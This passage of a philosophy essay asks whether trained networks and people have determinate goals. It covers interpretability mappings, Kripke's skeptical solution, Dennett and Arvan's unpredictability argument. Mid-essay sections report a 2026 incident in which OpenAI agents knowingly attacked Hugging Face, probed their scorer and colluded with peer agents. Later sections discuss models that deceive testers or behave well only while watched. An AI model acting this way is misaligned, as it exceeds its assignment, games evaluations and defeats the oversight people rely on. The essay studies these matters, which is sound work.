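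This is a modern version of an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1988. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. According to *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Suppose an automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock's exact physical condition is slightly different at each moment, so we can label its condition now "A", its condition a second later "B", and its condition a second after that "A" again. Under these labels, the rock has run the automaton. John Searle similarly concluded that any sufficiently complex object can be described as running any program.

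*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the usual reply, that a mapping must do more than label the states in a single run. It must also be right about what the object would have done in a different state, and nothing about the rock supports such claims. Chalmers proposed in the 1990s that a system must also divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. These requirements rule out the rock mapping but not Sutter and colleagues' mappings, which correctly predict the results of interventions on the network's parts.

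Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of admissible mappings: a system implements an algorithm if some mapping in that class reveals the algorithm's causal structure in the system. Most researchers admit only linear mappings, which include rotations. One reason for this restriction is that later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. The restriction also affects the results. On the sentence task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

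A researcher who allows only linear mappings can also miss how a network stores information. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. If she allows more complicated mappings, she risks finding whatever she looks for, and Sutter and colleagues think nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

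Linear mappings have since turned out to be less safe than they seemed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so it has no effect on what the model writes. Its value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Another number, which controls the verb, is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A researcher rotates the axes for these two numbers by 45 degrees, then copies the value on one new axis from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, leaving the value on the other new axis unchanged. The number that controls the verb goes from −1 to 2, so the model writes "the man next to the counter are".

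The researcher's axes connected the sex of the subject to the choice of verb, so the model now appears to use one to choose the other. The paper reports that a standard search method found false features of this kind in real models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. Passing an intervention test with a linear mapping is still some evidence, but a researcher also has to check that the model makes the same connection when nobody intervenes.

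### Dictionaries and translation manuals

Quine imagined linguists whose translation manuals conflict although each fits everything the speakers would ever say. Two feature dictionaries for the same network are similar in that each translates the network's states into its own list of features. But unlike Quine's manuals, most rival dictionaries do not fit the evidence equally well.

Different dictionaries for the same network usually differ in how well they fit. Leask and colleagues' dictionary with 768 features had a reconstruction error of 2.72 and used an average of 35 features per state, while the one with 98,304 had an error of 1.14 and used 44. A researcher can prefer the larger one because it leaves out less, or the smaller one because it is easier to read. In the second case she is choosing a tool, and the two dictionaries don't contradict each other.

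When two dictionaries fit equally well, there may be a simple way to convert one into the other. Suppose one dictionary has combined features such as "red circle", and the other has separate features for color and shape. Changing a red circle to a blue circle in the first means turning "red circle" off and "blue circle" on. In the second, it means turning "red" off and "blue" on and leaving "circle" alone. Both edits change the network's state in exactly the same way, so they must have the same effect on its behavior. The two dictionaries are like Fahrenheit and Celsius in Davidson's comparison.

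The network's later layers can also provide evidence for one dictionary over another. If one later component responds to red things of any shape, and another responds to circles of any color, separate features for red and circle describe what the network uses. If a later component responds only to red circles, a combined feature describes it better. A researcher choosing between dictionaries can examine many such physical facts, whereas Quine held that no further physical facts could bear on the choice between his translation manuals. She can therefore often find that one dictionary is better, and disagreement between runs is by itself evidence only that her method is unreliable.

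Rival algorithms are closer to Quine's translation manuals. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm match exactly under corresponding interventions, the match doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Similarly, Quine's proxy functions change what words refer to while preserving the truth of every sentence. If the same answers also count as right under each rival algorithm, which one the engineer picks may not matter much to her.

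Disagreement between algorithms matters more when it concerns errors. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares pairs of objects and gets one pair wrong. The network departs once from an algorithm that compares every pair correctly, but it perfectly follows another algorithm that has the exception built in. To say that the network misrepresents that pair, we have to prefer the correct algorithm even though it fits less well. This is the same choice as the one between GREEN with mistakes and SWITCH. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the correct algorithm because it is simpler and perhaps more useful for prediction, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

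### A feature labeled as a goal

Suppose the engineer trains a dictionary on her grid network and finds a feature that is active whenever the agent is heading for the green square. A language model labels the feature "goal: green square". If all the examples came from the training grids, "goal: top-right corner" would have fit equally well, so she needs states from other grids too.

She might find one feature or two in the agent that follows the green square on small grids and runs to the corner on large ones. A small dictionary might have a single feature for the agent's destination, active on every grid. If most of her examples are small grids, she will probably label it "green square" and regard the runs to the corner as mistakes. A larger dictionary might have one feature for the destination on small grids and another for the destination on large grids, which would look like the goal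 SWITCH. Since larger dictionaries often split features anyway, finding two features is poor evidence that the network has a goal with two parts. The evidence would be better if the later layers processed the two features with different weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting networks, recommends testing features through interventions. On the grid, the engineer can delete the feature and see whether the agent stops going to the green square. She can also activate it alone to see whether the agent goes there and whether anything else changes. These tests can show that the label is wrong. If the feature passes, she knows it helps send the agent to the green square. But like the channels that mark the cheese in the maze network, it may represent where something is rather than the agent's goal.

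A missing feature is even harder to interpret. The smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 left out features that the larger ones contained, and the rarest features in Pythia changed most between runs. A goal that affects the agent only in unusual situations would probably show up as a rare feature, if it showed up at all. So if the engineer finds no feature labeled "corner" in her dictionary, she has learned very little about what the agent will do on a grid larger than any it has seen.

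## Community standards and the goals of deployed systems

Even if nothing about a network makes its run to the corner a mistake rather than a success, the people who work with it will still want to call it one or the other. Kripke thought all talk of meaning is in this position. In the skeptical solution he proposed on Wittgenstein's behalf, no fact makes it true that a woman means addition by "plus", but other people may be entitled to say that she does.

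In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke says when other people are entitled to say that a speaker means addition. Her answers must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and her wrong answers must not often be bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is bizarre, while a slip in a recognizable attempt to add is not. If she gives bizarre answers, other people correct her, and if that fails, they stop saying that she means addition. The practice is useful because it helps a customer who wants five apples to tell which grocers will count as he does.

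On the same terms, the engineer may say that her agent's goal is GREEN as long as it mostly moves as she and her colleagues would expect of something that wanted to reach the green square. Kripke's condition allows occasional misses, so unlike Warren's theory, it lets her attribute GREEN to an agent that misses the square on 3 percent of grids. An agent that runs to the corner on every large grid would fail the condition, since its misses don't look like attempts to reach the square.

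Goals differ from words, however, because a system can understand a goal without having it. A dishonest grocer who hands over four apples and charges for five still means five by "five", because he agrees with his customers about what counts as five apples and acts against that judgment. Similarly, a language model might agree with everyone about which actions would achieve a goal and still not pursue that goal. Agreement in judgment is therefore enough to say that a system understands a goal, but to say that it has the goal, we also need agreement in what it does.

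### Who belongs to the community

The community for "+" is roughly everyone who adds, but a deployed system has developers, users and auditors, who may disagree. Suppose a firm buys the grid agent to park a robot in the corner of a warehouse, where there is a green mat. Someone moves the mat, and the robot goes to the mat instead of the corner. The firm's staff call this a mistake, but the developer calls it a success.

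Kripke's condition doesn't determine which group to follow, but this disagreement is mostly about what the robot is for. The staff could accept that its goal is the mat and still ask for their money back. Once people separate the robot's purpose from its goal, auditors are probably the best judges of the goal because they have the least reason to read their own wishes into the robot's behavior, though they can judge only what the developer lets them see.

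### What correction amounts to

The woman in Kripke's example lives among people who will object if she starts giving odd answers. Barman and colleagues observe that a language model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that even a community's ongoing practice settles only which answers count as correct, not what ability produces them.

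Deployed systems get more correction than benchmarks provide. Users object to an answer and the model may revise it, although its weights stay the same and the correction usually doesn't carry over to other conversations. Developers can also retrain the model, but this changes its weights, so the network that runs afterward is not quite the one people corrected. We could attribute the goal to the whole series of versions, much as we credit a person with one set of goals while her brain changes. This is a reasonable way to talk about a product, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know about the version now running.

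A developer can also publish a specification of how its models should behave, which at least gives outsiders a standard for criticizing that behavior. But the specification is also made of words, and the skeptic can reinterpret them just as he reinterpreted "count".

Incident reviews come closest to the correction Kripke had in mind, because people examine what a system did in a case nobody had planned for. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are not good enough for understanding incidents involving agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the main questions would be which "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and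 deployment produced them.

### Alignment as shared practice

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, use Wittgenstein's own later work to develop a theory of alignment without goals. They define alignment by performance, so a system is aligned if it does what people expect when given a command. In their view, no rule fully determines its own application, and people mostly apply rules alike because they have had similar training and live in similar ways. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya picture these influences as an onion, with culture on the outside, social groups inside that, and individual psychology at the center.

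They say that machines follow rules "mechanically", without these influences. If someone tells a friend to leave the room and not leave the room, the friend may take this to mean that he should stay put and let his mind wander. A machine would need further instructions to reach that reading. They also criticize the usual moral of stories about genies, that you get exactly what you asked for. In one comic strip, a man wishes to be famous and the genie murders him, which puts him in the newspapers. Saying that he got what he asked for assumes that the genie interpreted his words correctly.

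Developers often deal with such surprises by adding exceptions or by listing everything they value. If a system told to pack as many oranges as possible squashes them, the developer can forbid squashing or list intact oranges among her aims. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya doubt that anyone could complete such a list. They recommend showing the system how people of varied backgrounds carry out commands in many contexts. Alternatively, trainers of varied backgrounds could mark the system's own attempts as satisfactory or not. The trainers should not explain their verdicts, because the system could misinterpret the explanations too. Developers could also build different systems for people with different backgrounds.

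The grid network's reward was an unexplained verdict of this sort, and it fitted GREEN and CORNER equally well. More varied contexts would separate those two, but Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that their methods can't settle how to apply a rule in a context nobody foresaw. They say no standard exists in such a context for calling anything a misapplication. In their example, a chess player with one minute to move knocks over some pieces and spends time putting them back, and the rules don't specify whether that time counts.

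This is plausible for the chess player but too strong as a general claim, because only some new cases leave people unsure how to go on. Perhaps nobody has ever thought about a 12 by 12 grid with a green square at (3, 7), yet English speakers will all agree on which square is green.

The contrast between flexible people and rigid machines is also doubtful for language models, which learn from what people of many cultures have written. A model might well interpret the order about the room as the friend did. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya could reply that the model has merely encoded the context in further symbols. But if alignment depends only on performance, it shouldn't matter how the model came to respond as people do.

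### The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), then reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the automated scorer, and seemed to care less about stealing answers or finding legitimate solutions. They also attributed to the agents a general inclination to help their "peers", the other agents.

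The reviewers examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible. They also had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Stolen answers would have helped these agents little, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them a great deal. We ordinarily use this kind of reasoning to work out a person's motive, and here it makes the reviewers' conclusion more plausible than OpenAI's first account.

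The evidence about helping peers is harder to assess. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to get information for the rest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who called this "rational sacrifice". But the agents that recruited volunteers often chose ones that had little budget left, and one recruiter argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose. Giving up so little is weak evidence of devotion to the group. The agents may also have treated one another's requests as instructions, rather than wanting to help. One researcher pointed out that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because the causes in training were outside the scope of their review.

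Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had lied to them. Wijk calls its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited its scope.

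### Members or objects of the practice

GPT-5.6 Sol was among both the judges and the judged. That is acceptable in itself, since everyone who adds also judges other people's sums. But when copies of one model agree about one another's motives, their agreement counts for much less than agreement among people who learned separately. Relying on it resembles Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

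The agents also had standards of their own. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, and one recruiter urged an agent to honor its commitment. David Rein of METR, who did not take part in the review, wrote on X that OpenAI had a "complex mini-society" on its computers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, so an agent that refused was departing from the group's standards. If agreement within a community is all that matters, we need some reason to use our community's standards rather than theirs.

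One agent did refuse to participate after judging another agent's conduct malicious. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the online forum LessWrong includes the agent's reasoning. A reader asked for its name so that people could honor "virtuous agents".

The agents that joined in apparently didn't mean anything unusual by "allowed" or "unethical" either. According to the reviewers, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, and went ahead. Like the dishonest grocer, they agreed with people in judgment but not in conduct. This is some reason to count them as participants in the practice of judging actions. They were much less a part of the practice of correction. OpenAI deactivated the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so praise or blame can no longer change what it does.

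### A finite community and its rules

A community's responses are finite too, so its verdicts on runs will fit both GREEN and a variant of SWITCH that changes over at a grid size nobody ever considers. This would refute a theory that defines the right answer as whatever the community says. The skeptical solution avoids the objection because it is an account only of when people are entitled to attribute a meaning or a goal, not of what makes an answer right.

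But this entitlement depends on a rule, and the skeptic can ask which rule the engineers are following. Their rule may be to attribute GREEN to agents that go to green squares, or to do so until 2030 and then attribute GREEN to agents that go to corners. Nothing they have said or done so far excludes the second rule. If there is no fact about which rule they follow, there is no fact about whether they are entitled to say anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several versions of this objection, and it seems decisive against anyone who applies the skeptical argument to all meaning and still wants to talk of entitlement.

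George Wilson tries to save the solution by reinterpreting it. He reads it as allowing facts about meaning that don't consist in standards laid down in advance. What people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Alexander Miller objects that the skeptic can challenge these facts too. Even if Wilson is right about words, an engineer usually wants to know an agent's goal before the cases that would settle it arise.

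She would do better to accept the solution for networks only. If people do mean definite things, her colleagues can follow a definite rule for attributing goals even if no fact about the network determines which goal it has. This answers the charge of incoherence, but only if the argument she accepts about networks does not also apply to human meaning.

### Agreement, error and observation

A community can also agree about a system's goal and be wrong. Anyone who had watched Langosco and colleagues' maze agent during training would have said that it wanted the cheese. When it later ignored the cheese, they would have concluded that they had been wrong, not that its goal had changed when their opinion did. The reviewers' account of the July attack replaced OpenAI's because the reviewers had evidence for it, and nobody thinks the agents' motives changed in August. People who attribute goals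 treat them as something to discover. Someone who accepts the skeptical solution can describe this habit but can't claim that there was a goal to discover.

A system might also agree with the community only while someone is watching. Under Kripke's condition, people would be entitled to keep attributing the intended goal to it until they caught it doing something else. That is a serious defect if they want to use the attribution to predict what the system will do unobserved. In the July attack, agents that thought about altering their records wrote about fooling the scorer, and they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence of their motives than it would be from a system that expected reviewers to read it.

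The skeptical solution therefore licenses the practice of attributing goals. It licenses particular attributions only as moves within that practice, which others may challenge and the speaker may have to withdraw. It doesn't make those attributions true or add evidence about what a system will do next. The reviewers' claim about the scorer, including the doubts they attach to it, meets the practice's ordinary standards. Experiments might still show whether the agents wanted to help their peers or were only doing as they were asked. If no experiment could, people might still settle on one description, and the solution would entitle them to use it, but they would know no more about the agents than before.

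## Whether human goals are any more determinate

According to the parity argument, the engineer can't accept Kripke's skeptical argument for networks and reject it for people, because people and networks don't differ in any way that affects it. Quine, Davidson and Kripke were all writing about people, so if their arguments show that no fact settles which goal a network has, they show the same about the engineer, even though her colleagues can usually tell what she wants.

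Some people conclude from this that the skeptical arguments must be unsound, because people plainly do have determinate goals. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, takes this view of Quine's argument about meaning, and says that there is a fact about what people mean and that we can generally tell what it is. Others conclude that the arguments may well be sound but that the indeterminacy is harmless, since people have always lived with it.

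The first conclusion is less reassuring about networks than it seems, because the skeptic may have overlooked something that people have and networks lack. If he overlooked conscious experience, for example, he was wrong about the engineer but may still be right about her network. The second conclusion applies to networks only if whatever makes the indeterminacy harmless among people is also true of networks.

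### Quarters and quarter-balboas

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a certain state and accepts the coin. A worthless metal slug sometimes puts it into the same state. We call that a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters. Nothing in the machine itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

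Now someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell US quarters from quarter-balboas dated between 1966 and 1984. The machine works as before, but an American quarter now counts as a slug. Dennett thinks that what the machine's state means on its first day in Panama depends on whether anyone chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, and that if it arrived by accident, its state means nothing when it first accepts a coin.

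Few philosophers would object to this account of a vending machine. When Dennett raised such a case with Fodor, Fodor called it irrelevant because artifacts have only derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about things only because of how people use them. People supposedly have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else. Dennett denies this and interprets people by the same rules as the machine. He holds that if two interpretations of a person are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them correct.

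To argue for this, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and so hibernates inside a robot until 2401. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for 400 years. It makes its own plans and forms alliances, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. If its goals are still only derived from its owner's, he argues, then ours are derived too, because natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes. But natural selection had no intentions, and no manual lists what our parts are for. He concludes that our thoughts have no more precise a meaning than the vending machine's state.

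The last step is weak because an unplanned process can have a definite result, as when a river carves a canyon of a definite depth. Natural selection could likewise have produced creatures with definite goals, if something other than their origin makes those goals definite.

Dennett's more direct example is a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have come across is methane, but they know no chemistry. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug. Either they are mistaken, or "glug" covers both gases. Dennett thinks no fact settles which. This is the same question the engineer had about the run to the corner, and Dennett's answer is plausible. It should also hold for desires. If a man in the tribe wants glug for his lamp and a trader brings him acetylene, there may be no fact about whether he got what he wanted. But he definitely didn't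 want water, so the example supports only a limited indeterminacy.

### What wanting feels like

Some philosophers think that conscious experience determines what people mean and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines its title term as aboutness that comes from how mental states feel. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that how a mental state feels is unrelated to what it is about. They hold that each conscious thought or desire has its own feel, which would change if its content changed. They later wrote, with George Graham, that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". If they are right, Quine's linguist lacked a fact that could distinguish the two meanings, namely how the speaker's thought feels.

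Kripke considered the reply that meaning plus by "+" has a special feel. He compared this feel to a raw sensation, which would not determine the right answer to 68 + 57. Horgan and Tienson would say that the feel of a thought is already directed at something, as seeing a tomato is. But it is hard to see how a momentary feeling could make someone mean plus rather than a function that differs from it only for numbers too long to read. Galen Strawson answers, "It just can," a reply Pautz quotes in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*

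Pautz asks us to imagine people exactly like us in body, behavior and sensory experience, including hunger pangs and the words that run through their heads, but without this extra feel of thinking. They would insist, as firmly as Horgan and Graham do, that their thoughts obviously have determinate contents. If determinacy requires the extra feel, they would be wrong, so introspection can't be a reliable guide to whether content is determinate. This is a strong objection to calling determinacy obvious, though it doesn't show that the extra feel is missing or useless.

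Identifying the feel with a brain state doesn't help. Suppose a brain state is the feel of thinking that two plus two is four. Pautz points out that the same state could occur cut off from everything else in the brain, or play the role that the thought that five plus five is ten plays in us. In either case, it would be absurd to say that the person was still thinking that two plus two is four.

Other critics doubt that experience is tied closely enough to content to determine it. Bailey and Richards (2013) see reason to doubt that experience determines any content outside perception. *Character (Alone) Doesn't count* argues that two people could have identical experiences yet differ even in the contents that are supposed to depend on experience alone.

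Pautz proposes that sensory experience makes contents determinate, with help from facts about how a person's inner states function. He mentions that someone might then accept determinate contents for beliefs close to perception and radical indeterminacy for beliefs about electrons or arithmetic. Goals could divide in the same way, with a hungry woman's desire for food having a determinate content and her desire for justice a partly indeterminate one.

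People also have most of their goals without feeling them. A student who wants to become a doctor still wants it when she is asleep. According to the encyclopedia, Searle treats such standing desires as dispositions to have conscious ones. Horgan and Tienson appeal to their connections with conscious states, and Uriah Kriegel to how an ideal interpreter would read them. Each proposal relies on something the skeptic has already questioned.

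If conscious experience determines the content of goals, there is a real difference between people and any network that feels nothing, and better tests of the network would not remove it. But that claim is unproven, and the case for it is strongest when applied to what a person consciously wants at the moment.

### Evolution and training

The theories of biological function that assign contents to a frog's states apply to trained networks as well as to humans, so evolution does not clearly give human goals a firmer basis than training gives a network's. Evolution's record is also harder to read than training's. Dennett gives the example of wiring, found in animals from fish to people, that responds to left-right symmetry. Valentin Braitenberg suggested that almost nothing in nature looks symmetrical except another animal facing you. The wiring might therefore be for detecting predators, or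 predators and rivals and mates, or anything looking at you. Dennett thinks there is no principled way to choose among these.

The grid network's reward code checks explicitly for green, so what training rewarded is more determinate than what evolution favored in humans. But as Pietroski's kimu illustrated, the favored outcome need not be the goal in either case. So evolutionary history does not make human goals more determinate than the network's.

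Learning doesn't clearly make human goals more determinate than a trained network's, either. Dretske held that the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to minds. But he told Dennett in a letter that an artifact could in principle acquire original intentionality, though not at its creation. Its states might acquire meanings of their own as it learned from its surroundings. On his view, a trained network might have more in common with a person than with a vending machine.

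### People who go on alike

McGinn writes that other people are no more likely to mean "undetached rabbit part" than newly observed electrons are to be positively charged. He is surely right about the odds, since people have similar bodies and senses and learned to speak and count from others. It would be very surprising if someone went on in a quus-like way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million people who learned to add in the ordinary way would start answering 5 once the numbers were large enough, and that three in ten networks trained like the grid network would run to the corner once the green square moved. A thousand correct sums or successful training runs would not change either figure, because learners who would later deviate produce the same record as those who would not. We can therefore be almost certain that the person would keep adding correctly but quite unsure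 whether the network would run to the corner, even though their records are equally good.

Shared interests also help an interpreter. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses Noam Chomsky's observation that seawater contains far more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we call only the seawater "water". An interpreter with no interest in tea would have trouble guessing where we draw the line. The paper gives the same explanation for Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. But it adds that a correct interpretation would have to follow the lion's interests, not ours. The lion may mean something quite definite that we would have trouble guessing.

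Humans' shared nature mostly affects how reliably we can guess one another's goals. It may also help determine what those goals are, if Lewis was right to interpret his defective calculator by the standard of others of its model. A person belongs to a large kind that could provide such a standard for interpreting her odd answers, but it is doubtful that a network belongs to one.

### Knowing what one wants

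Searle objected to Quine that he knew what he himself meant, and Simon Blackburn raised a similar objection, which Hossein Khani discusses in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. Blackburn argues that indeterminacy may trouble an outsider who has only the physical facts about him, but that he knows what he is saying when he says that rabbits are good to eat. People could equally claim to know what they want.

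Quine used his rival translation manuals to extend the problem to a speaker's own language. If we translate English sentences into the language of the people who say "Gavagai" with one manual, then back into English with another, we get a perverse translation of English into English that fits everything English speakers are disposed to say. If a woman says "I know that I want a rabbit", the perverse translation reinterprets that sentence along with all the others. She will be just as confident of it under either translation, so her confidence can't show which is correct.

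This doesn't refute Searle and Blackburn. If she knows what she wants, there must be a fact for her to know. But her knowing it would not make it a fact, so we still need something else that does, such as experience. Self-knowledge clearly provides better evidence of what she wants, because other people can ask her.

People's sense of their own goals has limits even as evidence of what those goals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crispin Wright found people's immediate knowledge of their own meanings and intentions puzzling, because these have to fit what people will do in situations they have never considered. People sometimes get this wrong. A man who has always said he wanted to live by the sea may move there and realize he only wanted to leave his job.

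Machines could report their goals too. Dennett expects that his robot would have to monitor its own states, and that its opinions about them would probably be the best evidence we could easily get. The engineer has more reason to be cautious about a language model's reports, since developers can train a model to deny having a goal, as in AuditBench.

### The neighbor and the watering robot

Even if a person's goals were exactly as indeterminate as a network's, it wouldn't follow that relying on the network is as safe as relying on the person.

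A woman goes away and asks her neighbor to water her plants. One day a pipe bursts, and he finds the pots standing in water, so he puts down the watering can and calls a plumber. We could describe his goal as keeping the plants alive, or as making sure they got watered every day, which he thought the burst pipe had done. Perhaps no fact decides between these descriptions, but the woman has no reason to care, because her plants are fine either way.

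Now suppose she had used a robot trained only in dry rooms, and it poured more water into the flooded pots. We could say its goal was to water the plants every day, or that its goal was to keep them alive and it wrongly believed that more water always helps. The plants died, but the robot's goal is no more indeterminate than the neighbor's was.

The indeterminacy of human goals is mostly harmless because people usually respond to new situations in similar ways, at least in everyday matters like this one. The woman could rely on her neighbor to do roughly what she would have done. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent was not reliable in this way when the cheese moved. Language models learned much from human writing, so they may often respond as people would. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical and went ahead anyway.

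People's mistakes also tend to be more scattered. If one neighbor in a thousand would water a flooded pot, a thousand flooded households would lose about one set of plants between them. If they all used copies of the same robot in similar conditions, they would probably lose nearly all their plants or hardly any.

A determinate goal would not make the robot safe either. If its goal were unquestionably to pour a liter of water into every pot every day, the skeptic would have no objection, but the robot would still kill the plants by overwatering them.

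## Stating alignment claims when goals are indeterminate

The owner of a watering robot needs to know whether it will flood her plants, and she can find out without settling what its goal is. Developers who call a system aligned may likewise be able to say what matters without claiming that it has one particular goal. Marcus Arvan, the philosopher who called alignment "a fool's errand", thinks better wording can't help, because nobody could ever know enough about a language model to make reliable claims about its alignment.

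### Too many functions

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarizes an argument that he had published in the journal AI & Society. It has three premises:

- People can put a language model in an effectively unlimited number of situations, so there is no practical limit on the number of functions it may have learned.
- Researchers can get evidence from only a tiny share of those situations, whether they test the model's behavior or look at its weights.
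- For every well-behaved function that fits the evidence, infinitely many badly behaved ones fit it equally well.

Arvan concludes that no research can tell whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. His example is a pair of functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything a researcher could have observed before that midnight fits both. (The date has passed, but anyone can write a new version with a later one.)

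Arvan's problem is about induction, although these functions have the same form as quus. A model's weights already determine whether it would lie in the circumstances he describes, so there is a fact that researchers don't know. If he is right, claims about alignment are true or false, but nobody is justified in making them.

His premises are near enough to true. Strictly, a model that can take in a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000,000 possible inputs of full length, which is a finite number, but nobody could test them all. The weak step is from "infinitely many functions fit the data" to "no evidence favors any of them". By Bayes's rule, the odds on honesty after a test are the odds before it multiplied by

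(chance of the test results if the model is honest) / (chance of the same results if it will lie later).

Both functions predict the same results, so this fraction is 1 and the test leaves the odds where they were. But the odds need not have been even to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest function starts with a probability of 0.5, and that a function that begins lying n days after the test starts with 0.01/2ⁿ. There is one such function for every n, and together they have a probability of

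0.01 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.01.

The honest function is 50 times as likely as its infinitely many rivals combined, but that figure is only illustrative. The real odds depend on which functions training tends to produce, and researchers can measure this inductive bias in other networks.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies similarly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would be fatal. Much of their distrust of machine learning seems to him to rest on the idea that too many functions fit limited data. He objects that such a general worry can't explain why trained networks often do well on unfamiliar inputs.

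Arvan could answer that the evidence about other networks is also finite, so it fits both "networks trained like this stay honest" and "networks trained like this stay honest until next year". That is true, but the same argument counts against any prediction, including that a bridge will stand tomorrow. It also undermines Arvan's own remedy. He thinks AI will behave well enough only if people police it as they police one another, with incentives for good behavior and deterrents against bad. A record of systems responding to deterrents would fit "they respond to deterrents until next year" just as well as "they respond to deterrents".

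Arvan has a better argument that doesn't depend on counting functions. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so no one has tested what one would do with it. He adds that models can tell when they are being tested and sometimes deceive the people testing them. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility that a model behaves well only while it is weak or watched, and they are equally strong however many other hypotheses about its goals fit the evidence.

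### What might be unsettled

An agent might use the same weights to follow green on small grids and to run to the corner on larger ones, and never turn back. Its engineer could then know everything about it and still be unable to say whether its goal is SWITCH, or GREEN with mistakes on large grids. Philosophers have given three accounts of what is unsettled in such cases, mostly in work on vague words like "heap".

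Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. In his view, some exact number of grains makes a heap, but that number depends on how people use the word, in ways too subtle for anyone to track. If people had used "heap" slightly differently, the number would have differed, so even a correct guess would be right by luck. By analogy, the agent has one of the two goals, and nobody can find out which. The engineer could then be 60 percent confident that the goal is GREEN, but this would be of little use to her unless she wanted to help the agent get what it wants.

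David Lewis attributed vagueness to indecision about what words refer to. The Australian outback has no exact edge because many slightly different regions are equally good candidates for the name, and nobody has chosen one. Similarly, the meaning of "goal" may not settle whether a network's goal is GREEN or SWITCH, even for someone who knows every fact about the network. The engineer can then choose how to use the word. If she counts every run in which the agent heads away from green as a mistake, "its goal is GREEN" is true as she uses the words, although nothing about the agent has changed.

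In 2011, Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams worked out how the world itself could be indeterminate. Normally, the facts rule out all but one complete and exact way for things to be. If the world is indeterminate, more than one remains, and nothing settles which of them is actual. More exact vocabulary would not help the engineer in that case.

Lewis's account seems the best of these for a trained network. The weights are definite numbers and the chip does definite arithmetic with them, so it is hard to find anything in the world that could be indeterminate, unless having a goal is a basic fact beyond the weights, the training and the surroundings. No experiment could refute Williamson's account, but it requires that people's use of "goal", a word they learned for talking about one another, picks out a single answer for a device that few of them have thought about.

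### Truth on every admissible interpretation

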